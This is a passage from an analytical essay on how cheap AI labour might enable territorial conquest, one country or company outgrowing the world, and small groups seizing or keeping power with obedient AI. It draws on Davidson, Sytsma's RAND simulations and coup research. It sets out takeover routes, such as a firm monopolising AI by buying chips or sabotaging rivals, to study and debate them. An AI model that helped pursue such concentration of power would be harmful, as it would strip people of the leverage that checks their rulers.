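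Fighters also take skills learned in one war into other conflicts. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, report that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023. They add that cartel members reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to train with drones, though the growth in attacks began before those reports. More drones do not necessarily mean more deaths. Gunnarsson reports Uppsala programme figures showing about 14,500 deaths in conflicts between non-state groups such as cartels in 2025, the fewest since 2013.

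### How small forces took large empires

Small forces with better weapons have taken very large territories. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and took the Aztec capital two years later. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532. At Plassey in 1757, the East India Company beat the ruler of Bengal with about 3,000 soldiers against perhaps 50,000. If cheap AI labour gives one owner a comparable advantage, these cases suggest that conquest could be quick and require few resources from the winner.

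Technology explains only part of the Spanish conquest. Cortés already had steel, guns and horses in June 1520, when the Aztecs drove him out of their capital and killed hundreds of his men. He returned the next year with a small fleet built for the lake around the city and, more importantly, tens of thousands of soldiers from Tlaxcala and other peoples who hated Aztec rule. By then, smallpox had spread through the city and killed the new emperor.

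Weapons mattered more in Peru. In 1536, fewer than 200 Spaniards, with local allies, held Cusco for months against an army many times larger, which would have been very difficult without horses and steel. But Pizarro had arrived just after a civil war over the succession, and several peoples under Inca rule joined the Spaniards.

The East India Company had the smallest technological advantage of the three. More than two-thirds of its soldiers at Plassey were Indian, and the enemy commander Mir Jafar had secretly agreed to hold back most of the army in exchange for the throne. The company went on to conquer much of India with armies it recruited there and paid out of Indian taxes. By 1857 it had roughly five Indian soldiers for every European. Many of the Indian soldiers mutinied that year, and the company nearly lost the north of the country. Britain's government took over from the company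 the next year.

In all three cases, better weapons or organisation let a small group survive long enough to become a useful ally, and local people then supplied most of the manpower. Robots could supply that manpower instead. A conqueror using them would not have to share the spoils with allies like the Tlaxcalans or fear a mutiny like that of 1857, but would lose the guides and informers who came with allies, although AI systems might replace some of them. Divisions among the defenders would help an attacker just as much as before, but unlike Atahualpa, a modern government would know what had happened to its neighbours.

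Europeans ruled most of the settled Americas by 1700, more than half a century before the Industrial Revolution, so conquest on a continental scale did not require rapid economic growth. An owner of AI systems might likewise gain a decisive military advantage before the wider economy had changed much.

### Conquest since 1945

Conquest used to be a normal part of politics, but since 1945 governments have mostly treated it as illegitimate. In 2001 the political scientist Mark Zacher described this as a territorial integrity norm, a shared rule that states should not change borders by force. He counted about forty attempts after the Second World War, but few succeeded.

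Dan Altman, another political scientist, has revised this history with more complete data. *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020) finds that attempts to conquer entire states became rare, but attempts to take parts of them remained far more common than earlier studies had recognised. His book *Taking Territory* describes the same pattern of small, targeted seizures, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026).

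This fits the calculation about the lithium deposit, but the motives behind these seizures don't. *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* (Altman and Lee, 2022) argues that the material value of the land mostly fails to explain them, that people more often take territory to be seen taking it, and that officers' career ambitions are often the cause. If that is right, a higher V would add a motive for conquest that has been weak for decades. Commanders of robot forces would still have careers, and an ambitious one could start a small seizure without having to persuade any troops.

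Recent figures are worse than the long-run trend. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict trends*, counts 65 active conflicts in 2025, the most since 1946, and a rise in international ones from four to eight. SIPRI, which uses different rules, counts a rise in interstate conflicts from three to six. These numbers are small, and some of the conflicts, such as the fighting between Iran and Israel, were not attempts at conquest. Still, SIPRI considers the norm "under severe strain" because of annexations and occupations in Ukraine, the Middle East, the South China Sea and elsewhere.

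How well the norm of territorial integrity would survive cheap AI labour depends partly on why it arose. *The Return of Conquest?* notes that President Woodrow Wilson found the norm easier to defend because the United States had already finished its own conquests. Goettlich (2025), in *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves*, questions the common view that the norm is a product of the post-war order, and looks at restraint among nineteenth-century empires. Both accounts suggest that powerful states support the norm most readily when they don't want more land. Owners of AI labour could keep the peace among themselves without protecting anyone else, as nineteenth-century empires often did by respecting one another's claims while taking land from people too weak to defend it.

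### Nuclear weapons, coalitions and trade

Nuclear weapons are the most obvious reason to doubt that conquest would pay. Robots can make an invasion cheaper without making their owner's cities easier to protect. Suppose that seizing a country would bring an owner $500 billion more than the best peaceful deal, and that nuclear retaliation would cost $50 trillion. A 1% chance of retaliation is enough to cancel the gain. For a strip of land worth an extra $5 billion, a 0.01% chance is enough.

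But leaders often doubt that a rival would use nuclear weapons over a strip of land. Pakistani troops occupied mountain positions on India's side of the Line of Control in Kashmir in 1999, and Ukraine took part of Russia's Kursk region in 2024. Neither India nor Russia responded with nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence therefore works much better against the conquest of a country than against small seizures, and an owner could make a series of these, each too minor to justify a nuclear war.

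Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and many others have no promise of protection from any of the nine. Kempkey and colleagues point out that research on advanced AI and war has dealt almost only with great powers. By the argument in this section, the most tempting targets would be countries with valuable resources and no nuclear protection. AI might also help an attacker find a nuclear state's missile launchers and submarines. If that state could no longer count on being able to retaliate, it would be in much the same position as countries without nuclear protection.

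Other countries could still come to a victim's aid. Suppose ten countries would each lose $5 million if a conquest succeeded, and reversing it would cost $20 million. The ten would gain by reversing it together, but none would do it alone, and each would prefer that the others pay. If robots cut the cost to $4 million, any one of them would gain by acting alone. Voters might also object less to losing robots in a distant war than to losing soldiers. Cheap AI labour could therefore increase L by making it easier to rescue a victim, unless the conqueror's own robots pushed the cost back up.

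Expansion has often provoked resistance of this kind. *Vassals can be good for you*, a sceptical review of Liberman's book in Times Higher Education, notes that Japan's advance into Southeast Asia led to war with the far stronger United States, and that Soviet domination of Eastern Europe led to NATO and a costly arms race. Liberman deliberately leaves the losses from such resistance out of his calculation, but in both cases they probably exceeded the conqueror's gains.

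Sanctions look weaker. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze around $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves and cut off much of Russia's trade, but the occupation continued. A country whose robots made nearly everything it needed would have even less to fear from a blockade. Until a country reached that stage, its need for advanced chips would be a serious weakness, because very few countries can make them.

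People have long argued that the risk of losing trade discourages war, but trade and force have also supported each other. In the early seventeenth century, a governor-general of the Dutch East India Company told its directors, "We cannot make war without trade nor trade without war."

Garfinkel and colleagues, who quote this letter, show how trade can increase arming. In their model, two countries contest land that holds oil, and each divides its workers between making guns and making other goods. The more oil is worth relative to those goods, the more guns each side makes. In the earlier contest over a mine, each side spent a quarter of what the mine was worth, so doubling the price of the ore would double spending on arms.

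Trade changes the price of the contested resource. If both rivals import it, they can get it more cheaply abroad, so the land is less worth fighting over and both arm less. If both export it, they get a higher price than they would at home, so both arm more. Over a certain range of prices, the exporters lose more from the extra arming than they gain from trade. They would be better off if neither traded, but each still chooses to trade.

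Cheap AI labour could put many countries in the exporters' position. If robot factories needed far more copper and lithium than the world now mines, neighbours with a disputed deposit would have more reason to arm, even if neither owned any advanced robots. Minerals would also become more expensive relative to manufactured goods because robots would make those goods so cheaply. In the model, this change in relative prices leads to more arming, with or without trade.

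For large economies, who trades with whom also matters. Suppose two rivals sell different goods to each other. If one captures land and produces more of its export, the price of that export falls, which offsets part of the gain. Garfinkel and colleagues find that such rivals arm less than they would without trade. If the two instead sell the same good to outsiders, each has an additional reason to arm, because taking land from the other also weakens a competitor. Two owners of AI labour would thus be more likely to stay at peace if they traded different minerals with each other than if they both sold robots to the rest of the world.

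Trade can also shift power between trading partners. Smaller countries tend to gain proportionately more from it, and they can spend part of the gain on arms. If the two sides start out very unequal, the larger one can lose more in relative power than it gains in income. Garfinkel and colleagues therefore expect large countries to use coercive trade policy or to change the rules of trade in their favour.

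## How one country or company could outgrow the rest without fighting

A country could also become far stronger than all the others just by growing faster. It would pay for everything it used, and its neighbours might get richer too, but after some decades it might be producing almost everything in the world.

The fullest version of this argument is Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025). It starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other strengths large enough for complete world domination. Davidson asks whether economic growth alone could produce such a lead, which people usually imagine coming from better weapons. He sets aside the possibility that rivals would attack the leader first, and describes his conclusions as "lightly held".

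### Why a lead could widen by itself

Under ordinary growth, a larger economy keeps the same proportional lead. The American economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, and if both grow by 2% a year, it will still be about eight times the size in a century.

Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do all kinds of work, because a country could then spend its extra output on more AIs and robots, which would produce more output. Together with existing feedback, such as richer economies paying for more research, this would make growth speed up as economies got bigger. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect such an acceleration.

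The formula behind Davidson's graphs is

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t).

Y(t) is a country's output after t years, Y0 is its output at the start, and k measures how strongly size adds to growth. The formula follows from assuming that the growth rate is always k times output, so an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose k is 0.01, the leader starts with an output of 2, and the follower starts with 1:

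| Year | Leader's output | Leader's growth rate | Follower's output | Follower's growth rate | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2% | 1.00 | 1.0% | 67% |
| 25 | 4 | 4% | 1.33 | 1.3% | 75% |
| 40 | 10 | 10% | 1.67 | 1.7% | 86% |
| 45 | 20 | 20% | 1.82 | 1.8% | 92% |
| 49 | 100 | 100% | 1.96 | 2.0% | 98% |

The follower never gets poorer, and for the first 25 years its share of output falls only slowly. In year 50, the formula gives the leader infinite output, which is impossible, so growth must slow before then. The argument holds only if growth becomes fast enough before it slows. Davidson thinks output would have to double every couple of years, and finds it plausible that machines could eventually double in weeks.

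The lead can also be measured in time. The follower reaches the leader's starting output of 2 in year 50, so it is fifty years behind and stays that far behind. A fixed delay matters more as doubling times shorten.

If robots could build more robots, the country or company with the most robots would grow faster than its rivals only if its size also gave it better technology, through more research or more experience of production. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses American records of what each industry buys from every other to calculate that a fully automated economy could double about once a year with existing methods. An economy with twice as many robots as another would build twice as many new ones in the same time with the same methods, so it would stay twice as large.

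An early start would still matter. As Binder points out, a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year gives the leader four times the follower's production. If better technology later cut the doubling time to six months and the follower stayed two years behind, the leader would produce sixteen times as much.

### What trade does to the argument

The formula treats each country in isolation, but countries that trade extensively grow more like a single economy. America produces about a quarter of world output. Suppose it stopped trading while everyone else kept trading with each other, and that under the formula America started out growing at 1% a year and the rest of the world at 3%. Because growth accelerates, America's share would have fallen below 5% after thirty years.

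A leader therefore needs more than half of world output before it can manage on its own. Davidson thinks America could get there through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold around the Industrial Revolution, from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, America would produce about 70% of the total. The comparison is loose, because Britain started from a much smaller share and its rise took four centuries. China might also pass half of world output if it took the lead in AI.

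Together, America and its allies already produce just over half of world output. Davidson's figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to about 50.5%. Without Australia, the bloc's share would be 49%.

No country can make everything it needs, either. Making the most advanced chips requires machines from the Dutch company ASML and work in several other countries. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level, but the leader would still have more than half of the world's remaining output. If output then doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months. The leader could also reduce its trade gradually, or threaten to stop trading unless it got better terms.

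This works only if the break hurts both sides about equally. Suppose the leader produces 60 units and the rest of the world 40. If both fall to a third of their output, the leader keeps its 60% share. But if the leader falls to a third and the rest of the world only to half, each produces 20 and the leader loses its majority. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. That would favour an American-led bloc, though the estimate covers only one kind of shock.

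### Copying the leader

Followers can also copy the leader's technology. The formula assumes that each country's technology depends on its own output. If every discovery spread around the world instantly, each country's growth rate would depend on the whole world's output. All countries would then grow at the same rate, and their shares would stay the same however fast growth became. Whether the leader can outgrow the rest therefore depends on how long copying takes compared with how quickly the leader grows.

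Copying has often been fast. Japan and China grew much faster than America for long periods by adopting existing technology. The developers of the Chinese AI model DeepSeek-R1 copied and improved on American training techniques. Davidson adds that OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model made the model much easier to reproduce, because it included a graph of how performance rose with the computing power used to run the model. Competitors can train their own models on the answers of any model they can buy access to, and take apart any robot they can buy.

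When an American robot maker sells to a German factory, it makes a profit, but Germans also learn how the robot works. The sale raises American output today and lowers America's share of world output later. The robot maker cares about its profit and has little reason to care about America's share, so the government would have to block such sales to prevent the loss.

Davidson expects a lot of these sales, because AI would be most valuable when combined with factories, workers and raw materials, and most of those are outside America. American AI systems might tell German workers how to build robots in German factories, and those robots would then build the next generation there. If several AI companies competed for the work, German firms might keep most of the profit. But American companies might also buy the factories, which would give them control of machines around the world.

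How much a delay in copying matters depends on how fast the leader's output doubles. The table shows how many times larger the leader would be if both sides followed the same path and the delay stayed the same:

| Follower's delay | Output doubles every year | Every three months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.3 times | 2.5 times | 16 times |
| 7 months | 1.5 times | 5 times | 128 times |
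| 2 years | 4 times | 256 times | about 17 million times |

Being a few months behind would hardly matter to a follower with one doubling a year, but it would be disastrous with one doubling a month. The delay might shrink as everything else sped up, but probably only if followers had good AI to do the copying. Human engineers would still need months to take a machine apart and work out how it was made.

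### How far behind the followers are now

The best current evidence on copying comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The strongest are Chinese. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put them about three months behind the best closed models in October 2025. Since January 2026, they have trailed by an average of four months on Epoch AI's general capability index, a gap about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

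The delay is longer in hacking and other cyber skills. Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months in October 2026. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, put the open-weight model GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. CAISI, an American government body that evaluates AI models, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models" at cyber tasks. The Chinese model Kimi-K3 did better on general ability, coming third on an independent index when it appeared in July, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

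These figures suggest that knowledge about AI still spreads within months. But they compare only released models. A company that kept its best model for its own use could be further ahead than the figures suggest, and competitors couldn't train on that model's answers.

Hardware spreads much more slowly, and most of the world's AI computing power has gone to America. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as America's Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% as much by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they have less to reinvest.

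American export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, which partly explains this gap, but smugglers evade them. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total computing power. The plausible range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI also notes that Chinese customers can rent computing power in other countries, which American rules generally allow. According to Binder, the American government also temporarily put export controls on an AI model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, within days of its release.

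Davidson concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. It is unclear whether any country would make that effort. If America did, it would make itself and other democracies poorer for the sake of dominance, which many Americans would oppose. Davidson thinks it most likely that America and its allies would extend their chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries, though the allies might worry that some of them would later break away and do the same to the others. A small group that had taken over a government with the help of obedient AI could also block sales that would spread the technology. Even so, Davidson is "pretty unsure" whether the spread of technology would keep the leader below 90% of world output.

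The evidence from 2026 fits this verdict fairly well. Secrecy has kept followers no more than a few months behind, while hardware controls seem to have held them back more. But Binder argues that an automated economy could be built almost anywhere, since many countries have enough raw materials and the machines would make more machines. If that is right, the controls would have to cover robots as well as chips, and a few shipments that got through might be enough to start a rival economy.

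### Sunlight that nobody owns

A country could also grow by taking resources that no one owns yet. The largest is sunlight in space, because less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. Davidson suggests that capturing all of the sun's energy might raise output a billionfold, if there were enough raw materials to build the collectors.

This would not necessarily create a lead. A country with 60% of world output might build 60% of the collectors, which would leave its share at 60%. Its share would rise only if arriving first brought a disproportionate reward. For instance, if collectors could build more collectors and their number doubled every month, a country that started ten months before its rivals would have 1,024 times as many. Davidson thinks such an advantage is plausible but doesn't try to settle the question.

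Space resources could more easily make an existing lead permanent. Suppose a country with a quarter of the Earth's land and energy reaches 90% of world output because its technology is better. Technology presumably has limits, and once the leader reaches them, the others can catch up. The leader's share would then fall back towards a quarter. But if it used its temporary lead to take 90% of the sun's energy, it would stay far ahead even after everyone had the same technology.

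A leader might not have to break any law to do this. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim territory in space, including by using or occupying it, but its drafters were not thinking about how much sunlight each party may collect. A 2015 US law already lets American citizens own what they extract from asteroids. A leader that took no one's property and threatened nobody would not be committing appropriation as defined here, though it might leave very little for latecomers to collect.

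### Could one company do it?

Davidson considers it unlikely but "strikingly plausible" that one company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might get that monopoly by automating AI research first, then protect it by buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging its rivals. It would then control nearly all of the world's mental work, adjusted for quality.

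It would also need more than half of the world's physical capital (machines, factories, buildings and so on) before another company caught up. The rest of the world has roughly $400 trillion of it, or about four years' worth of world output. The company couldn't buy that much, so its machines would have to build more machines. Davidson supposes that it acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and then has nine months left. If the capital doubles every month, it grows to $2 trillion, then $4 trillion, and after nine doublings to

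$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion.

The result depends almost entirely on the doubling time. With a doubling every two months, the company would end up with about $23 trillion, and with one every three months, $8 trillion. Davidson estimates about one doubling a year for the period soon after AI reaches human level, which would give the company only $1.7 trillion.

Binder's calculation also gives about a year, though growth would start more slowly because so few robots exist today. Electricity generation alone would take about four years to double for the first time.

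Davidson later added a note to the essay that makes the company's chances look better. In it, Davidson argues that the clock should start at the end of a "software intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI software. By then the company's AI would be far more capable than the first human-level systems, and might be able to design machines that copy themselves much faster. This is reasonable, but nobody has built a factory that copies itself even once a year. For comparison, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter takes about nine months to double, according to Epoch AI, counting both better chips and higher production.

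The monopoly also looks some way off. According to Epoch AI, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Ownership is becoming more concentrated, but it is still divided among rivals. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) adds that the leading AI developers don't use most of this computing power, though the shares of OpenAI and Anthropic may grow quickly. A company seeking a monopoly without enough chips of its own would need the cooperation of the companies that own them.

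Governments would also have strong security reasons to intervene, because so much industry could be converted to making weapons. The company's main advantage over a country is that a single management decides on every sale, so it can refuse sales that would help others catch up.

### RAND's model of a lead that feeds on itself

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma 2026), models the same problem mathematically. A decisive economic advantage is an economic lead that reinforces itself until rivals can no longer catch up. The model tracks the gaps between a leader and a follower in AI quality, how widely they use AI and how much hardware they have to run it on. Some versions also include ordinary capital. All these gaps affect the gap in income. Like the other arguments here, the model assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and does what its owners want.

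Left alone, a gap tends to close as the follower copies and invests. Sytsma finds three routes by which a lead can grow instead.

The simplest route is an intelligence explosion, in which better AI helps to produce still better AI faster than the follower can copy it.

Another is a deployment flywheel. A leader with better AI uses it more widely, learns from using it, and improves it further. Let β be how much wider use improves the technology, ρ how much better technology widens use, and a and b the rates at which the gaps in technology and use would close by themselves. The lead grows if

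βρ > ab.

In one of Sytsma's illustrations, both gaps close quickly, at a rate of 0.2 a year, but β and ρ are both 0.9. The lead still grows, because the product of β and ρ (0.81) is far larger than the product of the two closing rates (0.04). In another, β is 0.05, ρ is 0.1 and both gaps close at 0.25 a year. The lead fades, because the product of β and ρ (0.005) is smaller than the product of the closing rates (0.0625).

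The remaining route runs through hardware. If chips are scarce, the leader can't use its AI as widely as it would like. But it can spend its higher income on more chips, run more AI, learn more and earn more. Let μ be how strongly extra income adds to hardware, and h the rate at which the hardware gap would close by itself. When investment responds quickly, the lead grows if

βμ > a(h − μ).

With β at 0.9, μ at 0.1, and a and h both at 0.2, the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.02. A chip shortage might therefore protect the leader from competitors who can't afford chips, even though it seems to hold the leader back.

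Nobody knows the values of these parameters, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with values picked at random from wide ranges. The leader got a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment responded either quickly or slowly, with 500 runs for each of the eight combinations. Sytsma focused on runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's, which requires the leader's income to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year.

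| Head start | Lead fades (fast / slow investment) | Hundredfold gap (fast / slow investment) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% / 24% | 46% / 39% |
| 6 months | 20% / 22% | 53% / 45% |
| 12 months | 21% / 20% | 57% / 46% |
| 24 months | 22% / 20% | 62% / 58% |

Across all the runs, 51% ended with a hundredfold gap, and the lead faded in 21%. In the other 28%, conditions favoured a growing lead, but after 20 years the leader was only about 30% richer on average. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but didn't change how often the lead faded, because that depends on the strength of the feedback.

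The 51% depends on the ranges that Sytsma chose and is not the probability that this will happen. The most important range is for the rate at which a lead in technology grows or shrinks by itself. That rate ran from −0.30 to 0.50, with every value equally likely, so about 62% of the runs assumed an intelligence explosion from the start. Those runs produced 1,942 of the 2,024 hundredfold gaps. Such a gap appeared in roughly 78% of runs with an intelligence explosion and about 5% of runs without one. If an intelligence explosion had a one-in-ten chance and the rest of the model stayed the same, the 51% would fall to about 13%.

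The upper limit of 0.50 is a rough guess. Sytsma assumes that automating AI research makes software improve four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for the economy, and that a quarter of the extra speed lasts as a lead after copying. The last assumption is about the point people disagree on. In the model, catching up also never gets easier as the gap widens. If it did, Sytsma notes, a lead that would otherwise grow without limit could level off at a very large size.

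Of the 82 hundredfold gaps that developed without an intelligence explosion, the hardware route produced 80 and the deployment flywheel produced two. These 82 gaps took longer to develop than the gaps with an explosion, which took about ten years on average.

### Whether anyone could stop it

Sytsma also reran the simulations that had ended in a hundredfold gap, this time with someone acting against the leader once its income was five times the follower's. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to chips, slows its research and makes it harder to turn income into hardware. "Ecosystem containment" mainly limits how widely the leader's products spread in other countries. The table shows how often each policy prevented the hundredfold gap:

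| Policy | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

Acting sooner helps, and strong denial that begins early enough prevents about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps even with an intelligence explosion. Sytsma concludes that timing may matter more than strength. The runs with an intelligence explosion fit that conclusion, but the runs without one support it less well. In those runs, strong denial has a success rate of 93%, compared with 30% for weak denial that starts at the same time, and strong denial works about equally well over a range of early starting points. The right-hand column is also based on only about 80 runs.

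The poor results in the left-hand column are partly due to how the model represents the policies. Even strong denial reduces the growth rate of the technology lead by only 0.06, when that rate can be as high as 0.50. Sytsma didn't simulate anything as drastic as shutting down the leader's largest data centres, which would presumably reduce the rate much more but could start a war.

Real export controls also work in the opposite direction from the simulated ones, which restrict the leader to help the follower. Today America leads and restricts China, and in the model, controls like these would widen the gap. They might still prevent an authoritarian country from dominating the world, but they could help an American-led bloc to do so, which is the path Davidson considers most likely.

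### From wealth to domination

Neither Davidson nor Sytsma shows that a country that outgrew the others could rule them. Davidson leaves out military questions. Sytsma distinguishes being able to dominate from intending to, and takes no position on how an economic lead would turn into political or military power.

A country can lose nearly all of its share of world output without losing its independence. In the first example, the follower's share falls from a third to 2% while its output almost doubles. Its people might be richer than ever, and the leader might want nothing from them.

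Wealth can lead to domination most directly through arms. Binder expects an automated economy to outproduce any rival in every kind of weapon, with no defence workers and few soldiers. In the guns-and-butter model, a side with a very large lead in resources can expect to win while putting only a small share of them into arms. A leader in that position could get most of what it wanted by threatening to attack. That would be appropriation, so a peaceful rise would have ended in coercion even without a war.

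Nuclear weapons weaken the link between economic size and power over other countries. America's economy is more than ten times the size of Russia's and perhaps a thousand times the size of North Korea's, but America can't dictate to either. A front-runner with a hundredfold economic advantage might eventually learn to find every submarine and shoot down every missile. Whether it could depends on physics and engineering as well as wealth, and neither the growth formula nor RAND's model includes this possibility.

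A leader could also gain power by selling AI labour that other countries come to depend on. Suppose a country's hospitals, factories and power grid run on AI labour from a foreign company. The company could demand political favours by threatening not to renew the contract, which might be legal. A country with its own AI could refuse, even if that AI was somewhat worse, provided it had enough chips to run it. Open-weight models could therefore protect a country's independence even if they never matched the leading models.

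The leader might also buy the follower's land, companies and newspapers. By year 49 of the first example, 2% of the leader's output would equal the follower's entire output, so the leader could offer almost any price. The follower's government could forbid the sales, as many governments already do for some kinds of property, but the ban would last only as long as the government could resist bribes and threats.

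Much would also depend on who controlled the leading country. Sytsma's model treats the leader as a single actor, while Davidson discusses the leader's internal divisions mainly because competing companies would spread its technology. A country that produced 98% of the world's output might still have elections, independent courts and rival companies, and its citizens could vote out a government that bullied foreigners. If a few people controlled the country's AI labour, the same growth would give them power over their fellow citizens as well as everyone else.

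## Seizing power at home when rulers no longer need soldiers and workers

A small group could also take over its own country, whether or not that country led the world. Until now, such groups have needed a lot of help, and several writers on AI argue that cheap AI labour would end this need. Their argument has four steps:

1. Rulers have always depended on many people to fight, run the government and produce the income they tax.
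2. Those people can refuse, which gives them leverage over their rulers.
3. AI labour could fight, administer and produce in their place.
4. Fewer people would then be enough to take power and keep it.

People's leverage depends on what it would cost to do without them. Suppose a general strike would cost a government $50 billion and replacing the strikers would cost $200 billion. The government would gain by conceding anything up to $50 billion to avoid the strike. If machines could replace the strikers for $5 billion, it would concede $5 billion at most, and it might never have to use the machines. In August 1981, President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers. The strikers had far less leverage than they thought, because supervisors, military controllers and colleagues who had not gone on strike kept much of the traffic moving.

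Leverage could also pass to a smaller group before it disappears. If machines did every job except repairing the power grid, a few thousand engineers could halt the economy, and the government would have to treat them very well.

### Soldiers who wait to see who is winning

The best evidence on soldiers' leverage comes from the political scientist Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014), which draws on a dataset of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and on 300 hours of interviews with people who took part in coups. Singh found that 80% of countries in sub-Saharan Africa had at least one attempt in that period, as did 67% in Latin America and 50% in Asia, according to Good Authority's review of the book, *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*.

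Singh argues that coups are coordination games, in which each person wants to do what the others are doing, rather than battles won by the stronger side or elections won by the more popular one. Suppose 100 officers will each join a coup if they expect more than half of the others to join. If they all expect this, all 100 join, and if they all expect the others to stay out, nobody does, even if their opinion of the plotters is the same in both cases.

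*The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) reports that most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took. They chose the side that looked likely to win, partly to protect their own soldiers. So soldiers have leverage, but they often don't use it to defend the law or the public.

Even so, plotters can't be sure that soldiers will obey, and this has sometimes saved a government. In Moscow in 1991, the plotters against Mikhail Gorbachev had much more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters. They called off their attack on the parliament at the last moment because they were almost certain that their troops would disobey, a risk they wouldn't have faced with obedient robots.

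Orbach, a historian, thinks Singh goes too far in dismissing ideology and civilians. Seven of the eight coups that Singh examines closely took place in Ghana, and the dataset leaves out everything before 1950. In Germany in July 1944, both sides assumed that soldiers would not follow a coup while Hitler was alive. In Japan in 1936, a revolt by junior officers failed once the emperor, whom the rebels considered divine, ordered the army to put it down. In Turkey in 2016, crowds surrounded the rebels' tanks. Singh could reply that beliefs mattered in these cases because they shaped what people expected others to do. Even then, the public's convictions can stop a coup as long as the people with guns care about them.

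A newer model suggests that ordinary soldiers never had much leverage over coups. *When Coups Win* (Capozza 2026) treats a coup as a coordination problem within an elite, where influence comes from arms, command and closeness to the centre of power, and extra followers add nothing to it. The model also explains why about half of all coups succeed: plotters wait until their chances justify the risk of execution.

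If Capozza is right, AI would do less to help a small group take power than the four-step argument implies, because small groups can already do it. AI could help more with keeping power. The political scientist Milan Svolik found that insiders removed about two-thirds of the 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. A dictator who could replace generals, ministers and bodyguards with obedient machines would be rid of the people most likely to bring the regime down. In Capozza's model, a junta that people fear too much also struggles to recruit, but a plotter who needed no followers could ignore that problem.

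Robots could make some coups harder. A captain who leads a revolt has to win over other units, and a robot that takes orders only from its authorised commander would not switch sides because the revolt was winning. Singh finds that senior generals' coups already succeed more often than those of junior officers. Automated armies would probably widen that gap, making revolts from below rarer and whoever is at the top more dangerous.

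### Mass armies and the vote

A ruler who needs millions of soldiers may have to give them something in return. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) cites earlier research that links the mass wars of the twentieth century to more progressive taxes, lower top incomes and the growth of the welfare state. It also notes that a handful of countries adopted universal suffrage around the time of the First World War.

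In their own study, they investigated what made armies large. They collected figures on the armies of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000, covering 443 country-years of war, and compared each country's forces before and after three dates: 1789, when the French Revolution began; 1859, when an army first made major use of railways; and 1970, around when effective cruise missiles arrived.

The French Revolution made no clear difference to the size of armies. After 1859, armies at war were larger by about two million soldiers on average, and the share of the population under arms was higher by 2.1 percentage points, a big change given that the average share in the eighteenth century was 1.6%. Railways could feed an army of millions, which would otherwise have starved once it had eaten everything nearby. After 1970, the share fell back to roughly its level before 1859. Countries with more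 railway track mobilised more people, and countries with cruise missiles mobilised fewer. The result for missiles is weaker, because great powers have fought few wars since 1970 and did not acquire missiles at random.

Technology therefore first raised and then lowered the number of soldiers rulers need. The decline partly tests the dependence argument. Britain stopped conscripting people in 1960 and the United States in 1973. If ordinary people's rights had depended mainly on their value as soldiers, those rights should have shrunk over the next fifty years. Inequality did grow in both countries, but everyone kept the vote, and public spending on pensions and health care rose.

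However, both governments still needed their citizens as workers and taxpayers, and their remaining soldiers were humans who could refuse orders. Nobody has seen what happens when a government doesn't need its people to work, pay taxes or fight.

Mass armies also do not reliably bring democracy. Russia introduced universal conscription in 1874 but had no elected national parliament until 1906. Communist China introduced it in 1953 and has never held competitive national elections. Rulers can use force, nationalism or land reform to get millions of people to fight, so being needed gives people a chance to bargain but does not guarantee that they will get much.

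### Rulers who live on oil

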